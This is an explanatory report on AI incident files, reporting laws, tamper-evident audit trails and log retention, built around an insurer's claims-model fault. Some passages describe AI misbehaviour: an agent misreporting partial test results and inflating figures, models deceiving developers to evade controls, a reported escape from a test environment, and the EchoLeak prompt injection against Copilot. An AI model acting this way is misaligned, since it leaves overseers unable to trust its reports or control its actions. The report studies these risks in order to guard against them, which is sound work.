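| 11 March, 08:15 | New severity | High: amounts reach the model 100 times too large, and about 15 more claims go wrong each day | Analyst |
| 11 March, 08:20 | Evidence | Copied the routing log, the amounts the model received and the settings of form and screen | Analyst |
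| 11 March, 08:30 | Escalation | Telephoned the claims manager and proposed reversing change 58 | Analyst |
| 11 March, 16:00 | Decision | Reverse it before the lines open tomorrow. Rejected paying all telephone claims fast, because of fraud | Claims manager |
| 12 March, 08:30 | Rollback | Old form back, conversion step gone, 20 test claims correct by each route | Head of payments |
| 12 March, 14:00 | Notification | Told the affected customers and the software company. No report to a regulator; reasons attached | Claims manager |
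| 16 March | Cause | Telephone screen bypassed the conversion step; team had listed the affected components from memory | Head of risk |
| 22 March | Remedy | New form released again, with the conversion step on both routes | Head of payments |
| 21 April | Check, closure | 20% of about 400 telephone claims since 22 March went to review | Head of risk |

Triage means deciding whether a signal is genuine and how urgent it is. Only 24.5 per cent of all claims went to review that week, so the insurer's old check would have missed the fault.

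The analyst raised the severity after opening a few claims and seeing the amounts. Both ratings belong in the file. A reader who saw only the final rating would wonder why the analyst took a day to escalate a serious fault, and would not learn that the first rating was based only on the delays so far.

Staff have to copy the evidence before they repair anything. The plan for reversing change 58 included correcting the stored amounts, which would have overwritten the proof of what the model had received. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires a provider investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also allows the European Commission's AI Office to order the companies it supervises to keep any data and documents it needs to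 assess compliance.

Two entries in the file record a decision to do nothing. The complaints handler was right that the claim was in the queue, but the entry doesn't show whether the handler asked why an ordinary claim was there. A better entry would have listed what the handler checked and what would reopen the matter, such as a second complaint about a telephone claim. The entry for the claims manager's decision not to notify a regulator includes the reasons, so a lawyer can correct the decision if it rests on a mistake.

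The cause entry is useful because it records that the team forgot a screen while working from memory, so the insurer can make a proper search compulsory. If it recorded only the human error, the obvious remedy would be to tell people to be more careful.

The rollback stopped the fault, but the delayed customers were still waiting for their money. Staff ran the 140 telephone claims from those days through the model again with the right amounts. Of these, 105 moved to fast payment, and the last was paid on 16 March. The rollback was also temporary, because the new payment system needs the new format from 1 April. Staff therefore had to check the version released on 22 March, and they used 400 claims to estimate the share going to review to within about four percentage points.

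### What each interval shows

| Interval | Claims wrongly sent to review | Weakness it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Change to complaint, 3 to 7 March | 45 | Tests covered only online claims, and nobody checked telephone claims daily |
| Complaint to alert, 7 to 10 March | 30 | The complaint reached nobody who watched the model |
| Alert to escalation, 10 to 11 March | 15 | The analyst rated the severity before looking at the amounts |
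| Escalation to rollback, 11 to 12 March | 15 | The decision took most of a day, though staff had rehearsed the rollback in 20 minutes |

The insurer could have caught the fault on the first evening. Ten or more of a day's 20 telephone claims would go to review by chance only about once in 400 working days, so a daily alert set at ten would almost never give a false alarm. On 3 March, 19 went to review. The insurer instead checked weekly figures, which came out on Wednesdays because staff enter some telephone claims late.

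The last interval is the easiest to shorten. The manager had approved change 58 on condition that staff stop it if any amount reached the model incorrectly. The analyst knew at 08:15 on 11 March that this had happened. If the condition had also given the analyst authority to reverse the change, the insurer could have done so before the lines opened at 09:00.

These calculations depend on recording when people became aware of the fault separately from when it occurred. The fault began at 09:00 on 3 March. The insurer received the first information about it at 19:40 on 7 March, a member of staff read that information at 09:20 the next day, and the analyst understood it at 08:15 on 11 March. If the file gave only 11 March, staff would appear to have fixed a serious fault the day after discovering it. If it gave only 3 March, they would appear to have ignored a known fault for nine days.

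The difference can also decide whether a company has met a legal deadline. If a law gave the insurer 15 days to report, the deadline would be 18 March counting from the change, 22 March counting from the complaint's arrival and 26 March counting from the analyst's discovery.

### Which incidents companies must report

The European, Californian and New York laws all count from the time when the company knew, but they describe that moment differently.

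| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Reportable events | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control, or from unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so clearly raises such a risk | Same as California |
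| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Clock starts when the company | Becomes aware | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

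The bill's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Few companies are known to have trained a frontier model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI in January 2026.

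California's duties already apply, as CalMatters (2025) reported they would from 1 January. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may send corrections later but doesn't have to. The law also doesn't require it to explain the cause or the remedy, so a file containing only what California requires would be a poor record of the incident.

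The public will learn little from these reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act this year, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Until then, the act tied reportable incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours, which can start before the developer has reached a conclusion. An engineer's message saying "this looks like the model got round the monitor" might be enough to start the 72 hours, so the file needs both the time of that message and the time of the formal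 finding. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

It is unclear whether the EU reporting duty in Article 73 applies yet. The July amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended *Article 113* limits this delay to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is outside that chapter, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in one of the postponed sections, so providers probably have nothing to report under it until December 2027. A deployer's duty to pass on news of a serious incident is also in a postponed section.

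When Article 73 takes effect, most providers will report to national authorities, but most of those that build a system on their own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office. DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The European Commission opened a consultation on a first attempt to clarify them (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

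Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets out the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code report within 2 to 15 days, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports must cover the chain of events, corrective actions and root cause. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of a model's weights. That limit comes from the code, since Article 73 has no such category. The firm adds that a company may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident.

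These duties don't cover the insurer, because its model is not a frontier model and is probably not a high-risk system. An insurer in the EU would still have to report major computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that for AI in financial services, only incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions, require an additional report under the AI Act. The insurer should therefore record who the 105 customers were as well as how many. People who claim by telephone may well be older or more often disabled than those who claim online, so a fault that delays only their payments could raise a question of discrimination.

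### The dispute over near misses

While investigating the cause, the head of risk learned that a claims handler had seen the fault on 4 March. A customer's £240 carpet claim had appeared on the handler's screen as £24,000. The handler corrected the amount, paid the claim the same day and told nobody, because the customer had lost nothing. If the handler had reported this near miss and the insurer had reversed the change before the lines opened on 5 March, 75 fewer claims would have gone to review by mistake.

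Incident definitions differ on whether an event that nearly caused harm counts. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes near harm. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, want mandatory reporting of all incidents, whatever their severity, and of near misses.

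The argument for wider reporting is that a near miss can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone, and that harms too small to attract attention individually may be severe in total. Aviation and healthcare already collect extensive data on near misses, as Ezell and colleagues note, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

The main objection is the workload for companies and authorities, especially if officials have to read every report. A near miss is also harder to define for an AI system than for an aircraft. When a chatbot's filter blocks dangerous instructions, the company could call that a near miss or a control that worked. A large provider may have thousands of such cases a day, and reporting them all would make the few that matter hard to find.

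The case for recording near misses internally is much stronger than for reporting them all to the state. The handler's note would have taken two minutes. For outside reporting, a narrower rule seems better, covering cases in which a safeguard failed and only luck prevented serious harm. California's clause on deceptive models is narrow in this way. It requires a developer to report such behaviour even if nobody has been hurt, while the other clauses all require actual harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. If a model does this but nobody is injured and the damage is limited, the developer's duty to report depends on whether the model's conduct counted as deception.

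If managers treat a rise in reported near misses as bad news, staff will stop recording them. The insurer should expect the count to rise after the March incident. At first, this would more likely be because handlers had started reporting near misses than because the model had got worse.

### Guidelines and templates for reports

An organisation can fill in an incident report only if it was already collecting the information. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring guidelines alongside their reporting template. They recommend that monitoring be continuous, calibrated, traceable, inclusive of impact and protective of privacy by default.

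Calibration includes setting tolerances for false and missed alarms and counting both. An organisation may filter out repetitive alerts to spare its staff, but the filter must be auditable and never hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. Under the guidelines, organisations should record inputs, outputs, versions and settings for traceability, along with organisational changes such as a new approval procedure. Staff should also record how many people an incident affected, how often, for how long and how badly, and the time of each observation.

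Some of these aims conflict. The insurer can trace a fault most easily if it keeps every claim in full, but those claims contain bank details and photographs of people's bedrooms. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and leave each organisation to decide how to balance the aims. The insurer could keep amounts, routes and versions for every claim under a code number and store the rest separately, with stricter access controls.

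Their template lets a company send an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one number. The company marks the start, detection and end dates as known, estimated or unknown. It describes what the system did without explaining why, then selects suspected contributing factors from a list that includes organisational problems and "unknown". This order makes sense because an early theory can otherwise shape the account of the facts. On 10 March the insurer's analyst might have written that the model was handling telephone claims wrongly, when it was correctly sending what looked like enormous claims to review.

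The template has two weaknesses as a model for an internal file. It has only one detection date, so the insurer could justify entering 7, 8, 10 or 11 March, and it has no separate fields for decisions or remedies. It does define the end date as the day the system returned to normal, which for the insurer is 12 March. The Commission's template doesn't define the end date, so the insurer could also enter 16 March, when the last delayed customer was paid.

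The Commission, the OECD and CSET ask for different facts about the system. The Commission's draft focuses on identifying the product by its EU database number, serial or batch number and software versions. CSET asks for technical documents such as model cards and datasheets. An investigator would learn a lot from either about the insurer's claims model, which was working properly, and perhaps nothing about the telephone screen. The OECD's framework covers the circumstances of use more fully, including how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted. Asking about interactions would have led the insurer closer to the fault.

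The templates also differ on cause. The Commission first asks two open questions: what went wrong and what the likely cause is. It leaves the root cause for the final report. The OECD and CSET use detailed categories from the start. The OECD has the reporter state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers explanations such as human error, intentional misuse or overreliance on the system. Categories make it easier to compare thousands of incidents, but they encourage people who learned of the problem only a day earlier to guess. Open questions avoid this, though Sidhu and colleagues warn that they may produce uninformative answers without guidance.

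These differences partly reflect disagreement about what reports are for. An authority choosing cases to investigate needs a short report quickly, while a researcher looking for patterns needs the same categories from every company. The insurer can serve both if it keeps a full file and fills in each form from it. The Commission's draft, act legal notes, has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A company using the draft should state which it is at the top of the report.

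### What investigators need when an agent fails

A claims model turns one set of inputs into one route, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps, use several tools and read text written by strangers, so investigators can learn little about what went wrong from its final action. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and link each to the records that could confirm it.

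Suppose the insurer later uses an agent to book plumbers. On Tuesday a customer reports water coming through the ceiling, and the agent books a visit for Friday although a plumber is free on Tuesday afternoon.

| Type of cause | What it covers | Possible cause here | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The system prompt doesn't give emergencies priority | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change log |
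| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | The calendar service returned Monday's copy | Customer's request, data the agent received, tool version, errors and state |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent overlooked the date on the copy | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

All three explanations could be true at once, since system and contextual factors make a cognitive error more likely. Each explanation points to a different repair, so the insurer could change the prompt, fix the calendar service or make the software reject out-of-date copies. "Cognitive" here describes observable flaws in what the agent does, and Ezell and colleagues stress that they don't assume it thinks like a person.

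The investigator also needs a time and an identifier for every entry to put the steps in order. They need the exact model version, the temperature and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, to rerun the failure. The insurer also has to save the state of outside tools. The calendar service may show the correct appointments by Wednesday, and without a copy of its earlier response nobody could tell whether the tool or the agent caused the failure.

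Much of this material is private. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the incident report contain redacted logs, the versions involved and basic facts about the tools, while the developer and deployer keep complete logs for investigators who ask for them. They suggest storing full logs for a set period and extending that period when an investigation begins. Someone has to stop the automatic deletion, and the incident file should record who did so and when.

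The framework's main real-world example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Copilot is an assistant with access to a user's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Public information shows that Copilot's scaffolding blocked neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first would call for separating users' requests more clearly from outside text, and the second for training the model to refuse. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the change log for Copilot's defences, including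 the repair, to find out which happened. Even the traces might not settle it, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions.

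## How can a reader tell whether records are complete and unaltered?

The insurer's analyst copied the routing log on 11 March 2027, before anyone repaired the currency fault. An auditor who opens that copy a year later needs to know whether anyone has edited it since, and whether every telephone claim was logged. Cryptography can expose most kinds of editing but can't reveal a claim that nobody logged, so the auditor also needs a second source to compare with the log.

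### An audit trail for language models

The facts about an AI system are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording technical events and human decisions in a single time-ordered file. In one of the paper's invented cases, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank has to find out which version of the model and which prompt were in use that day, and who had approved them.

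Every event in the file has the same core fields. For the insurer's change of 17 August 2026, the entry might look like this:

| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 2 |
| Time | 17 August 2026, 14:05 |
| System | Claims platform |
| Actor | Fraud analyst |
| Type of event | Configuration changed |
| Model, dataset and deployment | Claims model 4.2; no dataset; household claims |
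| Details | Water-damage cut-off lowered from 70 to 40 |
| Previous hash and own hash | Two strings that link the entry to the one before it |
| Signature (optional) | The claims platform's |

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the training, deployment and monitoring tools send each event to a file, and staff enter their decisions through a form. The store layer keeps the events in that file, which programs can only add to. The use layer lets an auditor check the file for tampering, search it and export part of it. The organisation can also log each export as an event, to record who looked at what.

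Human decisions are recorded as three types of event. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches that something is true, for example that testing is complete. Each event includes the person responsible, the reason, the models or deployments it applies to, any conditions, and links to supporting documents.

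Because decisions and technical events are recorded in one sequence, a program can check their order. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the rules for a high-risk system might require an approval before every deployment. Under a similar rule for configuration changes, the insurer would have found the August change the same day, because no approval came before it. Waivers help with emergency changes because a program can raise an alert if a change outlasts its waiver.

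The design is a proof of concept. A small open-source Python library implements part of it and shows that developers can add such logging to common tools with little extra code. The library doesn't encrypt the records or restrict access to them. How auditors and developers would use such a trail is a question for future research. Ojewale and colleagues also point out that a busy system can produce millions of records, and that a trail shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another.

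### A chain of three entries

The library protects the file with a hash chain. It calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. The library uses the standard SHA-256 function, whose results are 64 characters long. A toy function is easier to follow. It adds the entry's cut-off to seven times the previous hash, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, with a starting value of 10.

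| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Calculation | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January 2026: cut-off approved at 70 | 10 | 70 + 7 × 10 = 140 | 43 |
| 2 | 17 August 2026: cut-off lowered to 40 | 43 | 40 + 7 × 43 = 341 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 November 2026: cut-off restored to 70 | 50 | 70 + 7 × 50 = 420 | 32 |

Suppose someone wants the August change to look minor and edits entry 2 so that the cut-off falls only to 65. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 65 + 7 × 43 = 366, which leaves a remainder of 75, but the stored hash is 50. If the forger changes the stored hash to 75, entry 2 passes the check but entry 3 fails, because it still lists the previous hash as 50.

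With the toy function, a forger could find another value that also produces 50, since there are only 97 possible results. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. A real chain also covers the time, the actor and every other field, so changing any of them breaks the chain.

### What a chain misses

A forger who can write to the whole file can also recalculate the hashes that follow a changed entry. After changing entry 2, the forger puts 75 into entry 3 as the previous hash and recalculates entry 3's own hash as 13, so every hash in the chain is correct. An ordinary laptop can do this for a million entries in seconds.

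Removing the newest entries is easier still. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still pass, because no later entry contains entry 3's hash. If someone deletes entries 2 and 3, the file shows a cut-off of 70 and no trace of the August change. On its own, a chain can reveal entries missing from the beginning or middle but not from the end, although Ojewale and colleagues state that replaying it confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail.

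| What someone does | Why the chain still passes | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the newest entries | No later entry contains their hashes | Send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider every day | Entries added since the last copy can disappear |
| Rewrites an entry and recalculates all later hashes | Every sum is correct | The same outside copy; a separate signing key for each writer | The outsider may help the forger |
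| Never logs an event | There is nothing to hash | Compare the log with an independent count | The event may be missing from both |
| Logs something false | The hash protects the false entry | Compare the entry with a source that its writer doesn't control | Both sources may share the error |

Suppose the insurer sent an outsider the message "three entries, latest hash 32" on 30 November. The rewritten chain ends in 13 and the shortened one in 50, so neither would match it. The message contains no customer information, so it is easy to share. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described linked timestamps of this kind in 1991. Their company, Surety, later published a hash every week in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, because nobody could alter every copy of the newspaper. Ojewale and colleagues list outside timestamping as an option for stronger protection, but it should be standard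 for a file that may become evidence in a dispute.

A commercial timestamping service is a better choice of outsider than the software company that built the claims model, which might be as keen as the insurer to hide a fault. An outside copy proves only that an entry existed by a certain time. If the analyst lowered the cut-off at 14:05 and entered the change at 17:50 with a false time of 16:30, the copy sent at 18:00 wouldn't reveal the false time.

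Separate signing keys limit what one person can forge. If the platform signs routing entries and the claims manager signs approvals, a database administrator who recalculates every hash still can't produce the manager's signature on a false approval. Signatures don't stop the administrator from deleting an approval, which is another reason to keep the outside copy.

To find events that never reached the log, the insurer needs a count from another source. For example, if the system that receives claims gives each one a number and issued 1,000 numbers last week, but the routing log contains 988 entries, the insurer knows that 12 claims are missing and which ones. The bank's payment file is less useful because a missing claim would appear there only after payment, which can take weeks. The count also has to be independent, because an administrator who controls both the claim numbers and the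 log can remove a claim from both.

False entries can be honest mistakes. In March the log recorded a claim of £185,000 because the model received that amount, although the customer had claimed £1,850. A hash chain would only have preserved the wrong figure, but checking the log against the recording of the customer's phone call would have quickly revealed the error.

### What the draft standards require

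ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging. The final text doesn't appear to be out yet. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, has "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in its title but still lists the standard as a project and offers only the December 2025 draft. The details below come from the 2025 draft and may change.

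The draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings. Operation covers events such as software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests. Automated monitoring covers signs of attack, bias or drift, as well as inputs outside the system's intended range. Human oversight covers manual interventions and audits. Both of the insurer's faults would fit these headings, because the August cut-off was a manual intervention and household claims for £185,000 were unusual inputs, which the platform could have logged on the first day.

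The organisation chooses which events to log according to risk, and its technical documentation must explain and justify the choice. An auditor can therefore ask why the organisation left an event out. This works less well for risks that nobody has thought of, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

A typical log entry contains the time, the source of the event, a code for its type, the data itself and a severity level. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that for errors the draft covers the failed operation, any retries or fallback, who was notified and how the system recovered. The organisation needs rules on who may read, write or delete logs. It should keep entries long-term only if a law or regulation requires it, and must then store them durably, with secure backups. Third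 parties may have access if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

Several of the draft's smaller provisions help an auditor judge completeness. Entries should be in the order the events happened, and the documentation must justify how accurate the timestamps are. It must also specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory. Overwriting the oldest entries would destroy evidence, carrying on without logging would leave a gap, and stopping would leave customers waiting. The insurer could reasonably let fast payments stop when the log is full, as long as staff receive an alert at once.

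CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a European draft mainly for providers, builds on the international standard. It connects logging to the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. Smith describes the division between the two as deliberate, with the international standard supplying the technical basis and the European one relating it to the law.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 draft | prEN 18229-1 draft |
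|---|---|---|
| Aim | Logs that support monitoring, audits and repairs in any AI system | Logs that serve the purposes in the AI Act |
| How to choose events | By risk to the system's intended purpose | By risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and by whether the event may indicate a substantial modification |
| Traceability | Links between events and log entries where risk requires them | Enough detail to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose |
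| Special rules | None for a particular use | Extra records for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd |
| Latest stage | Final draft, spring 2026 | Consultation from 28 May 2026 |

Two definitions in the European draft are useful to any operator. The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so an unaltered log can still lack integrity if it has errors or gaps. It also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so if the insurer's analyst is on holiday and nobody takes the weekly reading, the platform should record that the reading is missing. Otherwise, an auditor would have to notice one missing line among thousands.

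The standards catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the European draft, about six months before the Act's rules for listed high-risk uses apply. The standard might appear earlier, because AI standards may skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. A provider that builds its logging around the first edition will probably need to revise that logging fairly soon.

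### Records written by AI

Many organisations now let AI systems write test reports, change notes and incident summaries. These are convenient and often more thorough than what a tired engineer would write, but even a fluent report can leave out an obstacle or overstate a result.

A model generates its report after the work, in the same way as its other answers, rather than copying it from a record of what happened. If the model misunderstood the task, it will probably describe the task wrongly too. In a long session, the software may also have dropped earlier steps from the text the model can see, so the model has to guess what they were. Training on users' ratings may also encourage models to report success, just as it may have helped to make GPT-4o flatter people in 2025.

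Suppose the insurer asks an agent to repeat the test of 200 claims from change 58, but the file with the last 40 claims is missing. The agent runs the other 160, all of them pass, and it reports that "the test claims passed". That wording is defensible, but the manager will assume that all 200 passed. The server's log would show 160 test runs and a "file not found" error. The insurer should therefore have the server write the log and give the agent no permission to change it, because a log the agent could edit would not be independent of the agent's report.

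A log of commands shows whether a test ran, but not how good the result was. An agent might report that 95 per cent of its letter summaries were accurate when the handlers' grades come to 90 per cent. To catch this, a person or a separate program has to recalculate the figure from the grades. It is sensible to let the model write the explanation but take every number in the report directly from the system. The insurer can also ask the agent to list each step it skipped or failed to complete, but should check that list against the log.

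The audit trail should list the model and its version as the actor for any entry a model wrote. If the entry carries only the name of the employee who started the agent, a later reader will think a person observed what it describes. The record should also show whether anyone checked the entry and what they checked it against. An approval based only on an AI summary is weaker evidence than one from a manager who also saw the log.

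### Complete logs and private conversations

If the insurer keeps customers' private details in a separate store, the audit trail still needs a link to them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording a hash of a request's text, along with information such as the request's time and size. They also warn companies against using the trail to justify surveillance of their workers or customers.

A hash doesn't always hide the text it was made from. Britain has about 1.8 million postcodes, so anyone who finds the hash of a customer's postcode can hash every postcode and look for the match. To prevent this, the insurer can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and store that number with the text.

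The same method lets the insurer delete personal data. If the trail contains only the hash, the insurer can destroy the text and the random number when a customer is entitled to deletion, and the chain will still pass its check. But nobody can then rerun the claim or find out whether the entry was true. CEN's draft therefore requires the provider to keep the logs if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, until people can identify the harm and its source.

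A court can also override a deletion policy. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers believed that ChatGPT conversations would contain evidence that the chatbot reproduced their articles, and that some of this evidence was disappearing as users deleted their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

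OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users. Its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands in order to protect user privacy* (2025) explains that it normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and most paid ones, but not the versions for large companies and universities, or business customers whose agreements with OpenAI provided for no storage. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, and the duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September.

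Both sides had a reasonable case. OpenAI was the defendant, and its routine deletions could have destroyed evidence against it, even unintentionally. But millions of people with no part in the dispute had deleted their chats expecting them to be gone within a month. Preserving only a random sample of deleted chats would have protected most of those people and still shown how often the chatbot reproduced articles. The court accepted sampling at the next stage of the case, when it ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. If one chat in a million reproduced an article, a random sample of that size would contain about 20 examples.

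An operator can promise to delete data only as far as the courts allow, and it should say so in its privacy notice. Collecting only the data it needs is safest, because no court can order it to preserve a conversation it never stored. If it receives a preservation order, it should record the pause in deletion as it would during an incident. Otherwise, an auditor might mistake two years of old conversations for a breach of the deletion policy.

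### When one side holds the evidence

Outside copies and independent counts matter most when the company that holds a record could lose money because of it. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the data the car had recorded just before and during the crash.

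Tesla said for years that it didn't have key data from a fatal crash. *The Washington Post* reports in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash. Then a hacker found it.* (2025) that the plaintiffs eventually hired a hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the car. The recovered files showed that the car had sent the data to Tesla shortly after the crash, and Tesla then found a copy on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence. Tesla's lawyers said it had made mistakes but hadn't deliberately concealed anything.

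In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The jury was ruling on the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict doesn't settle why the data went missing. Outsiders often can't tell whether records are missing because they were badly organised or because someone hid them. US federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to keep it from the other side.

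A hash chain on Tesla's servers wouldn't have solved this problem, because the plaintiffs would still have had to rely on Tesla to search them. They succeeded because the car held a second copy outside Tesla's control. If the car had also given its owner a receipt for the upload, listing the time, file name and hash, the plaintiffs could have shown from the start that Tesla had received the data.

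The insurer could do something similar with little effort by including the claim number, the time, the route and the hash of the log entry when it acknowledges a claim. The customer with the burst pipe could then have shown in November that an entry for her claim existed on 9 September. The hash wouldn't show why the model sent her claim to manual review, but if the insurer later produced an altered entry, its hash wouldn't match the one in her email.

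## What records does the law require, and for how long?

Several laws now set minimum periods for keeping AI records, from six months to ten years, and others set none. A hash can show that nobody altered a log entry, but only if the entry still exists when someone asks for it. The insurer's customer complained two months after making her claim. If she had sued after two years instead, the claims platform might already have deleted its log to save space.

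Few of these laws apply to the claims model. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires insurers to keep a record of each complaint and how they resolved it, usually for three years, but that rule doesn't cover the model's log. Suppose that in 2028 the insurer opens an Irish subsidiary to sell life insurance, which it prices with a new model from the same software company. The EU's AI Act lists life insurance pricing as a high-risk use, so both companies would have duties under it.

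| Law or guidance | Who keeps or supplies it | Record | For whom | How long | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical and quality-management documentation | National authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | The same providers | Automatic logs under their control | Authorities, on request | At least 6 months | Same dates |
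| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Authorities, on request | At least 6 months | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Post-market monitoring plan | National authorities | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation | 2 August 2026 on paper; the dates above in practice |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose model providers that sign it | Model documentation, including old versions | The AI Office and companies that build on the model | 10 years after the model goes on the market | 2 August 2025 |
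| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Model inventory and "adequate" documentation | The bank's managers and examiners | No period; not binding | 17 April 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Anything they redact from published safety documents | State authorities | 5 years | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | State authorities | 5 years | 1 January 2027 |
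| California's employment rules | Employers with five or more staff | Applications, selection criteria, automated-decision data | Civil Rights Department and courts | 4 years | 1 October 2025 |
| Texas's AI law | Developers and deployers | Descriptions, performance metrics, known limitations | Attorney general, on demand | No period | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developers and deployers of automated decision tools | Records that show compliance | Attorney general | 3 years | 1 January 2027 |

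### The dates in the amended AI Act

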